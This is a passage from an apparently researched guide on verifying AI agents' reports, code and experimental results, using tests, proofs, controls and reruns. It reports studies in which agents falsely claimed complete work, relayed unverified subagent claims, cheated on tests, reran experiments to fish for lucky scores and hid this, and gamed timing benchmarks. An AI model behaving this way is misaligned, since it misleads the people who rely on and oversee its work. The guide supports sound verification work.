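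FaithDetector, whose error rates appeared in the first section, lists a report's claims and checks each against the trace. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-6 Astra, the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and the baseline caught 60%. When FaithDetector flagged a claim, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 79% for the baseline. FaithDetector scored 93.1 and the baseline 80.4 on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed claims and false alarms and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight.

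The comparison doesn't isolate which part of FaithDetector helped, but it supports checking a report claim by claim rather than asking for an overall impression. The same team built the detector and labelled the reports, so the detector and the labels may share some errors. FaithDetector was also sometimes too strict. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although the installation command normally creates it. A claim marked "without a record" should therefore be checked briefly, not automatically rejected.

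### Why the rates differ

The studies counted different things, and 80.4% and 37.24% are shares of different totals, so the figures don't show that agents misreport twice as often in tests as in real work.

| Study | What counted | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a complete review, or an undisclosed gap | 774 reviews with untouched files | 80% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 55% |
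| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | 435 real reports | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | A false account of the agent's own work | 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back | 23% |
| Wang and colleagues | A completion claim that the records contradict | 61 final reports | 15% |

Even the 55% and the 37% aren't comparable. OverclaimBench covers only claims about coverage, but it also counts gaps the agent didn't mention. Yang and colleagues looked at every kind of claim about the work, but didn't count omissions alone. Their total also includes reports whose claims couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the records, so 37% is probably too low. It is still the closest estimate for someone about to rely on an ordinary coding report, but OverclaimBench is the better guide for a review of several hundred files.

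### Claims from subagents

Many agents delegate parts of a job to subagents, which do the work and return a summary. The main agent may then repeat a claim without having seen any evidence for it, and can leave out the subagent's uncertainty. The audio explanation in the table came from a subagent that said the component might be failing, but the main agent reported this as the cause.

Delegation can still improve the work. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 87% to 97% and the share of planted defects reported from 50% to 70%. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Because far fewer reviews were incomplete, the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report still fell, from about 46% to 31%.

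A subagent's summary is another report, so a reviewer needs the subagent's own trace to check it. It also helps if the main agent states which parts it delegated. In one accurate OverclaimBench report, Claude Fable 5 named the parts of the system it had handed to a subagent and the findings it had then verified itself.

### What developers publish about false completion claims

AI companies test for this behaviour too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and risks) for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

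Some published results show large improvements. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, so a low rate on one honesty test may not carry over to other kinds of reports.

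Broader measures of model behaviour are harder to apply to an agent's claims that it has completed a task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but those flags cover much more than false reports. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. That finding concerns cases where the model is instructed to assert falsehoods, and the OverclaimBench prompts contained no such instructions.

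### Correct facts and wrong verdicts

A report can get every fact right and still reach the wrong conclusion about whether the work is complete. Gao (2026) gave models the recorded results of software checks and asked for the facts and a verdict (*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*). In one set of 50 responses, the model Qwen3 got the facts right in 40 but the verdict right in only 32. In the other eight, it was too cautious and declined to reach a verdict.

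In another test, all 122 verdicts the models delivered were correct, but 16 came with misreported facts and 11 with statements that went beyond the evidence. A reviewer should therefore separately check the verdict, the facts, and whether any statement goes beyond the evidence.

Gao also describes a repair in which the agent's edit broke a function that the test program needed to start. Neither of the requested tests ran, yet the agent reported the bug as fixed. Gao records such a result as unknown, since the tests neither passed nor failed. A repair counted as complete only if the tests passed on the exact final version of the code. That rule would catch many claims based on tests of earlier versions, but it doesn't establish what passing tests prove.

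### Possible causes in training

One explanation is that training rewards reports that look successful. Developers train many agents by scoring their attempts, and a grader that sees only the agent's summary may score a convincing one higher than an honest account of unfinished work. The most direct evidence in Smyth and colleagues' review comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues cite a related case where a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores from a model judge without making it more accurate.

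The training tasks may also have been too easy to reveal the problem. If a model finishes all the work it reports during training, training can't distinguish whether it has learned to finish the work or to say that it has. The difference would show only on longer jobs, where finishing takes much more effort than claiming to have finished. This explanation would fit the high rates in OverclaimBench, but OverclaimBench includes no experiment that tests it.

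OpenAI tried to correct o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, were still misleading in 94% of the reviews they left incomplete. Training on impossible tasks may not teach a model to admit that it didn't finish a task it could have completed.

Changes over time are weaker evidence. Tang and colleagues found that developers pushed back less often per message between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of those episodes that involved false self-reports rose. They suggest that rewards may favour working code over honest reporting. But the rising share doesn't show that false reports became more common, because pushback fell overall. The rise was also not statistically significant within editor or command-line sessions alone. Part of it may come from the growing use of command-line agents, where false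 self-reports make up 27% of the episodes, compared with 20% in editors.

### Records to ask for

Requesting records before the work starts is easier than reconstructing them later. The harness should save them automatically, because an agent that chooses its own evidence can leave out something important.

| Reported action | Record to ask for | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Read a set of files | List of files opened, with line numbers | A separate list of every file in the set |
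| Ran a command or test | The command, its full output and its exit code (a number a program returns when it ends, normally zero for success) | Whether the intended check ran, and on how many items |
| Changed the code | The diff, which lists every changed line | Each place the agent reported changing |
| Delivered or deployed a fix | The version identifier at the destination | The version that contains the fix |
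| Found the cause of a fault | The test that ruled out other causes | Whether another cause would give the same result |
| Relied on a subagent | The subagent's trace | The wording and certainty of the claim |

An exit code of zero is not enough on its own to confirm an agent's report. Gao describes a helper program that could end with a message that all tests were clean when it had failed to start any of them. Yang and colleagues recommend that the agent put the relevant record next to each claim and list what remains unchecked. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves readers' decisions, but it would at least save them from searching a long trace.

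### The second claim in the upgrade plan

The agent planning the database upgrade wrote, "I read all 40 migration scripts and all 212 tests pass." The engineer first checks whether it read the scripts. A short program confirms that the project has 40 scripts, then searches the trace for text from each one.

The trace contains text from 31 scripts. The other nine appear only as names in a folder listing, which doesn't count as reading them, so the claim is a misreport.

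For four of the 31 scripts, the agent requested only the first 50 lines of a longer file. Two others changed after the agent had read them, because a colleague updated the project that afternoon. The trace is therefore evidence that the agent read the full current version of only 25 scripts.

The engineer corrects the entry in the list of claims and tells the agent to read the remaining 15 scripts and report anything that depends on the version 8 file format. The engineer then runs the same search on the new trace to check that the agent has read them all, since asking the agent would only produce another claim.

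## Checking code with tests and proofs

A trace can confirm that an agent ran its tests and that they all passed, but not that the code is correct. How strongly passing tests support that conclusion depends on what they check and who controlled them. The quickest checks on code take seconds and need no judgement, so an engineer can run them on every change. Writing good tests takes longer, and proving a program correct used to take so long that few projects attempted it.

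### Building the code and looking up its packages

A program that parses follows the grammar of its language. If it also builds, a compiler has turned it into something a computer can run. In languages such as Java and Rust, a successful build also shows that the functions the program calls exist and receive the right type of data. Python doesn't check this in advance, so a Python program that calls a nonexistent function can start normally and fail only when it reaches that line, perhaps weeks later. In any language, a program that builds may still compute the wrong thing.

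Most programs also install packages, which are bundles of other people's code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples, and *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended were invented. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. These rates are no better than those of the best commercial models of 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did no worse than the others.

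Very small models still often invent packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that they invented about 25% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant reference text before it answers, reduced this to 11.5%.

A script can check in seconds whether every package name exists, and it should do so before anyone installs anything. A package that exists can still be unsafe, because attackers can register names that models tend to invent, and installing the package then runs their code. Churilov found that only about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, but at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Anyone installing an unfamiliar package should therefore also check its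 age and publisher.

The lookup can also raise false alarms. Python programs load the PyYAML package under the name "yaml", for example, so a checker that searches only for the loaded name may reject correct code. Churilov's earlier counts included such false alarms and relied on outdated package lists. Correcting both problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

### Running the existing tests

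If a test that predates the agent's work fails, either the change broke something or the test checks behaviour that someone meant to change. If every test passes, the change has preserved whatever those tests check, which may be a small part of the program.

It also matters which tests ran. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, runs only the test files that human developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took patches (proposed code changes) that three coding agents had written and the benchmark had counted as correct, and ran all the tests in each project. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. The tests that exposed them already existed, so running all of a project's tests is one of the easiest ways to improve the check.

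### Tests that the agent wrote or could edit

An agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably make the same mistake in both the code and its tests, so the code will pass. If the agent could also edit the existing tests, they may pass only because it changed them to fit the code. Unlike the false reports in the previous section, these passes are real, so rerunning the same tests won't reveal the problem.

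Models differ widely in how often they cheat, meaning they pass a check without doing the task. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* are 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

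These rates depend heavily on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, and that the next most honest model cheated 39% of the time. Even at 0.8%, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, a model would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks.

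Restoring the original test files before the final run undoes any edits to them. When the agent wrote the tests itself, the usual remedy is to have someone else write hidden tests from the requirement and withhold them until the agent has finished. AgentSWE, in which Wang and colleagues had coding agents build other agents, shows how much hidden tests can matter. For each agent to be built from scratch, the coding agent saw the full requirement and two example cases, while the researchers withheld six more. Runs that finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

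A model judge did the scoring, and the researchers designed the hidden cases to cover parts of the requirement that the examples left out, so a drop in scores was to be expected. But the requirement stated those parts, and a customer would have needed them. The hidden scores stayed low even when the researchers told the coding agents to test their work or gave them more example cases.

Hidden tests become less useful if the agent sees the details of each failure and tries again, because it soon learns what they check. An engineer should therefore save some of them for the final check.

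### One small function and seven checks

Suppose the shop in the upgrade example has the rule "Orders over $50 ship free." The old code checks whether the total is greater than 50 (`total > 50`). An agent rewrites the function so that a total of exactly 50 also qualifies (`total >= 50`). The project has two tests, one for an order of $20 and one for $80.

| Check | Result | Does it find the error? |
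|---|---|---|
| Build the code | It builds | No |
| Run the existing tests | Both pass | No |
| Write a test from the requirement for an order of exactly $50 | It fails | Yes |
| Property-based test: adding to an order never removes free shipping | No violation | No |
| Differential test: run old and new code on last year's orders | They disagree on orders of exactly $50 | Yes, if there were any |
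| Mutation test: change `>=` to `>` and rerun the existing tests | Both still pass | It shows that no test covers $50 |
| Prove that the function grants free shipping exactly when the total is at least 50 | The proof succeeds | No |

**Property-based testing** checks a rule that should hold for every input. A program generates hundreds or thousands of inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule, which can uncover cases nobody thought of. But both versions of the function satisfy the rule in the table, so no number of inputs would tell them apart. Even with a better rule, random inputs can miss a rare case. If the program picks totals at random in whole cents up to $1,000, it picks exactly $50 about once in 100,000 tries, so a run of 1,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including it. Many tools deliberately try special values such as zero, but $50 is special only under this shop's rules.

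**Mutation testing** measures how well the tests detect changes in the code. A tool makes a small change to the program, producing a "mutant", and reruns the tests. If a test fails, the mutant is "killed". The mutant in the table survives because no test distinguishes it from the original program. In this case, the mutant is the correct program. The tool can't detect that because it doesn't use the requirement, but the surviving mutant gives the engineer a reason to ask what should happen at $50.

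A perfect mutation score can therefore coexist with wrong code. If the agent had added a test expecting a $50 order to ship free, that test would have killed the mutant while requiring the wrong behavior. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them and a person has to identify them. With a test suite that takes one minute, 500 mutants need more than eight hours of computing, so it is sensible to mutate only the code behind critical claims.

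**Differential testing** runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. It suits upgrades and rewrites, where behaviour should mostly stay the same, because nobody has to work out the right answers. It can't find errors that both versions share, and it flags intended changes along with mistakes.

Wang, Pradel and Liu used this method to look for wrong patches that ordinary tests had missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that depend on the changed code and has a model write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the human developers' fix, or the reverse. One patch was for a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. When automatic evaluation was off, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent skipped the check whenever evaluation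 was off, which removed the error message and satisfied the benchmark. PatchDiff then tested a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version rejected and the agent's version accepted.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches that had passed the benchmark. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. The rest were not clear errors, often because the issue description was too vague to establish which behaviour was right. Counting also the patches that failed existing tests, the researchers estimate that about 11% of the patches that passed the benchmark were wrong. PatchDiff used a small model from 2024 to write its tests, so it may well have missed some differences. An engineer without a human fix to compare against can compare the agent's code with the version before the change, and check that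 only the requested behaviour differs.

### Code that passes and still isn't good enough

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it behaves correctly. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

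Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu counted only wrong behaviour, which probably explains much of the gap between their 11% and METR's "roughly half". The two studies also used different agents.

The agents in METR's study date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Newer agents may do better. The other 31 AI patches, covering 27 issues, had failed the tests, and the maintainers judged a patch acceptable for only one of those issues. At least for these projects, failing the tests was strong evidence against a patch, while passing them was only moderate evidence in its favour.

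### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Tests check only the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every possible input. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language also used for mathematics, the author writes the statement and every step of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was an AI agent.

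Such proofs used to take too much work for most software, but AI is changing that. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) describes how a general-purpose model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed zlib's test suite, and the model then proved the code correct for every input.

The kernel can contain errors. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. It was invalid because it exploited a kernel bug. The developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they fixed the bug an hour after it was reported. One protection is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines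 to check new results* points out. Using several kernels matters for proofs nobody can read, such as the 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A larger risk is that the proof is valid but proves a different statement from the one people had in mind. Cook considers this far more likely than a fault in the proof assistant. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math finished a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large class of mathematical symmetries. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem,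 for which the team had to use a different route.

Someone who wants to rely on this result doesn't need to read the 43 million lines. They do need to know that the Lean statement expresses the classification. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. If the code defined one of those families so loosely that it included every finite simple group, the kernel would still accept the theorem, but the theorem would be trivial. The reader therefore has to check three things:

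- the final statement;
- the definitions it uses, and the definitions those depend on;
- the assumptions, including any axioms beyond Lean's standard ones and any gaps that the author marked as unproved.

A program can list a proof's assumptions and compare the statement it proves with one that somebody else wrote earlier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a Lean proof for which a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's main library, and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. When no earlier statement exists, experts have to read the new one. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists did this for OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. They confirmed that the Lean code addressed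 the right problem, though they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

The kernel also doesn't check the text that accompanies the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty argument that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the chatbot to write that argument in Lean. It instead returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have thought the original argument was sound.

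Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one written estimate is stronger than the closest one in the Lean code. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and don't say that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anyone who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper therefore has to find it in the Lean code or check the written argument separately.

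### A proved program that loses every order

The same gap between statement and intent can appear in ordinary software. Suppose an agent writes a program to copy the shop's orders from the old database to the new one, and proves this specification:

*Every record in the new database is also in the old database.*

This rule doesn't guarantee a faithful copy. A program that copies nothing satisfies it, because an empty database contains no record that could break the rule. The proof would be valid even though every order was missing.

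Adding the reverse condition, that every record in the old database is also in the new one, rules out the empty copy but still allows the program to merge duplicates. If records hold only an item and a date, two customers' orders can produce identical records, and one of them could disappear without violating either condition. The specification has to require that each record occurs the same number of times in both databases.

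Even the corrected version depends on an assumption about what counts as the old database. If the software that reads the old files skips damaged records before the copying program receives them, the proof doesn't cover the orders in those records. Cook met this kind of problem while working on Amazon's drone programme. Formally verified collision-avoidance software was guaranteed to work if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do.

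A useful way to test a specification is to ask whether an obviously bad program would satisfy it. This applies the idea of mutation testing to the specification. Trying the empty copy would have exposed the flaw in a minute, long before anyone started on a proof.

### The 212 tests in the upgrade plan

The second half of the agent's sentence was "all 212 tests pass". The engineer first compares the test files with the versions from before the agent started and finds no changes. The test output in the trace confirms that all 212 tests passed. But the settings file for that run pointed to the version 8 database, which the company already uses, so the result provides no evidence about version 9.

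The engineer changes the setting and runs the tests again on version 9. 209 pass and three fail. Two of the failures are harmless, because the tests check for the exact wording of an error message, which changed in version 9. The third test checks that a customer's orders appear by date. The shop's code never included an instruction to sort them, but version 8 happened to return them in that order. Customers would have noticed the difference, so the engineer adds the instruction to the code.

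The tests also never open a file that version 8 wrote, because each one creates a few made-up orders in an empty database. To cover this gap, the engineer runs a day's worth of recorded queries on the converted copy from the pilot and compares the answers with those from a version 8 copy of the same data. In the list of claims, "all 212 tests pass" becomes "210 of 212 tests pass on version 9 with newly created data; the other two differ only in the wording of an error message". The comparison on converted data gets its own entry.

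## Checking experimental results

Engineers can check code with tests written in advance, but an experiment usually has no such test because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues point out that an accuracy of 0.91 is correct only for a particular data split, random seed, preprocessing method and definition of accuracy. If an agent changes one of these, its program can still run without errors and produce a genuine number, but for a different question.

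A careful user would check an experimental result in roughly this order:

1. Rerun the experiment from a clean state.
2. Repeat it with new random seeds.
3. Inspect the split between training and test data for leakage.
4. Compare the result with a baseline that had the same budget.
5. Run a control with a known answer.
6. Have someone rebuild the key step independently.
7. Compare the wording of the conclusion with the size of the effect.

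Reruns mostly take computing time, while rebuilding a step can take a person days. Checking the wording comes last because the earlier checks often change the size of the effect.

### Reruns and new seeds

Rerunning an experiment from a clean state means using a new machine or container with only the code, the original data and the written instructions. Otherwise, files left over from earlier attempts may supply part of the result. A clean rerun also exposes steps the agent did by hand and reported numbers that no run produced.

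Many research agents don't come with the records needed to check their results. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found released code for 83% of them, but released seeds or traces for only 38%. They didn't test whether the code runs.

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of a model's training data. Running the code again with the same seed should give nearly the same result, which confirms that the reported result came from this code. Running it with new seeds shows how much of the result was due to luck.

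Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and a new method beats the old one by one point after a single run of each. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance. With n runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages is √(2/n). Twenty runs of each would reduce it to about 0.3 points, which would make a one-point gain fairly convincing.

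### Choosing the best of ten

New seeds don't help if the agent keeps only the best run. Suppose an agent tries ten variants of a model that are in fact equally good. It measures each once, with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of one point. Some variants score too high by luck and others too low, and the agent reports the highest. On average, the reported variant looks 1.5 points better than the average of the ten. The false gain grows slowly with the number of attempts:

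| Variants tried | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

A fresh test set removes this false gain, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over to new ones. On the new set, the winner's expected score is the same as the other nine variants'. The new measurement is still noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The agent has to pick the winner first and use the new set only once. The false gain returns if the agent measures all ten variants again and reports the best.

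When the variants differ in true quality, part of the best one's lead remains on a second test. If their true quality varies as much as the noise does, the best of ten will lead by about 2.2 points on the first test and 1.1 on the second. A fresh test set also can't remove luck from training. A lucky seed may have produced a better model even though the method is no better, and only training again with different seeds will reveal that.

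*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found this kind of selection built into two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both had access to test scores when choosing which experiments to report, and they favoured experiments with strong test scores even when training or validation results were weak.

Agents may also select lucky runs on their own initiative. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to invent a better way of training a language model. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It mentioned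 them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

Luck can come from the hardware too. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the research group Fulcrum asked models to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Claude Fable 5 resubmitted its program to try to get a faster machine. It also did some of the work before the timer started and left the processor idle for 60 seconds so that it would run cooler. The measured improvement by the end of the search was 22.0%, but it fell to 7.6% when the researchers removed these tricks and ran the best program 200 times.

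A report should give the number of attempts as well as the best result. If it doesn't, the trace may show how many runs the agent made.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training, so a model can score well without learning anything that helps with new cases. The same record may appear in both sets, or one customer's orders may be split between them. A program can find exact duplicates in seconds, but someone who knows the data has to look for subtler leaks, such as a field that staff fill in only after the event the model is meant to predict.

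To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes that no model could have memorised. They then reversed 20% or 30% of the answers at random. If 20% of the test answers are wrong, a method that hasn't seen them can't be expected to score above 80%, so a higher score would suggest cheating. Neither of the two systems they tested looked at the test data during training. But both sometimes used only part of the data, or made up their own, without mentioning it in the resulting paper. A reader should therefore also compare the number of records analysed with the number supplied.

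Leakage can also come from a model's memory. In the Epoch AI experiment, the researchers compared the agents' inventions with a published method called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol and Fable 5 had never seen SDPO, but GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, apparently had. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and didn't mention this in its write-up. An apparent discovery may therefore be a memory of someone else's work, which is a good reason to search for earlier versions of the idea.

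Such flaws are hard to find in a finished paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Newer models are much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best one found 99% of errors in a test on policy research. But neither people nor models can count discarded runs that the paper doesn't mention.

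### Baselines with the same budget

A weak baseline makes a method look better than it is. In Fulcrum's experiment, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cut the starting program's training time by about 23%. Most of the reduction came from shortening a training schedule that the researchers had deliberately padded so that the program would reliably reach the required accuracy.

A fair comparison also gives both methods the same budget. By a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded the gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

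Which of two methods scores higher can even depend on the budget. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems. The best agents scored four times as high as the humans when both had two hours, but the humans scored slightly higher when both had eight. Those agents are long out of date, but the point about budgets still applies.

Copying the baseline's score from an earlier paper is also risky. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on the same test, depending on the settings. On a coding benchmark, changing the harness moved a model's score by up to 15 points. An agent that claims a gain of three points should have run the baseline itself, in the same set-up.

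### Controls with a known answer

A negative control contains no effect, so the analysis should find none. For example, a model trained on data with shuffled answers should do no better than chance on the test. A positive control contains a planted effect, which the analysis should find. An analysis that fails either control can't be trusted on the real question.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, used random genes as a negative control. They audited findings by Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours at a time. Kosmos had claimed that the activity of certain genes predicts how cells respond to radiation, or whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. For each claim, Nusrat and Nusrat counted how often randomly chosen genes did at least as well:

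| Kosmos's predictor | Result | Random genes that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| The gene OGT | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| The gene CDO1 | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| Twelve genes, by how well they rank patients' risk | 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing | 1.7% | Uncertain |
| The same twelve genes, by how strongly risk rises with their score | Hazard ratio of 2.46 | 37% | Uncertain |

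The first claim rested on only four cell lines, and the correlation was in the opposite direction to the one Kosmos had proposed. The hazard ratio best shows why a control matters. More than a third of random gene sets produced an effect at least as large, possibly because many genes reflect how fast a tumour's cells multiply. Without that comparison, most readers would take the hazard ratio's p-value of 0.007 on a standard statistical test as strong evidence.

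Even the CDO1 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 (0.39%) did at least as well as CDO1, so if Kosmos searched through all of them, it was bound to find a predictor this good. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos, so their test can't rule this out. Testing CDO1 on new cell lines could rule it out, for the same reason that a fresh test set works in the example with ten variants.

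The problem gets worse as true discoveries become rarer. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows mathematically that a check with a fixed rate of false acceptances will eventually accept false findings faster than true ones. This is the base-rate effect again, so an agent that works through the obvious ideas first will need stricter checks later.

Positive controls matter most when an agent reports that something doesn't work. If the experiment would also have missed a planted effect, its failure to find a real one is very weak evidence that none exists.

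### Rebuilding the key step

A rerun repeats any mistake in the code. To find such mistakes, someone else has to write the key step again from its description, without looking at the original code. This check takes the longest, so it makes sense to rebuild only the step the conclusion depends on.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to measure the accuracy of the system they developed. They took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked experts to confirm or refute each one with their own analysis or literature search. The experts didn't have the system's code or sources. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

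| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Even so, they are probably less accurate than the data analyses. The conclusion, which most people act on, may therefore be the least reliable part of a report.

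### Does the conclusion match the effect?

Some conclusions can't be supported by any analysis of the available data. In one study, Kosmos looked at chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the animals were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. But the data included only the amounts present at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out new production would require measurements over time.

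Other write-ups credit the wrong cause. In one of Fulcrum's runs, Fable 5 found no real speed-up, yet its final report claimed to have gone "from a ~12 s baseline to 1.88 s". It had actually started at about 2.17 seconds, and the program it was given already used several of the techniques it listed. The write-ups in the Epoch AI experiment misled more subtly. They described the new mechanisms truthfully and at length, but left out that these did little or already existed.

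The usual test of a claimed cause is an ablation, which means removing one component and rerunning the experiment. If the gain remains, that component didn't produce it. Ablations are easier when the agent has changed one thing at a time. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule for its research agents.

A reader can then rewrite the conclusion to include the number. "The method substantially improves training" might become "the method improved the score by 0.4 points, and runs vary by one point". If the sentence no longer sounds worth acting on, the original wording was too strong.

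### Answering open-ended research questions

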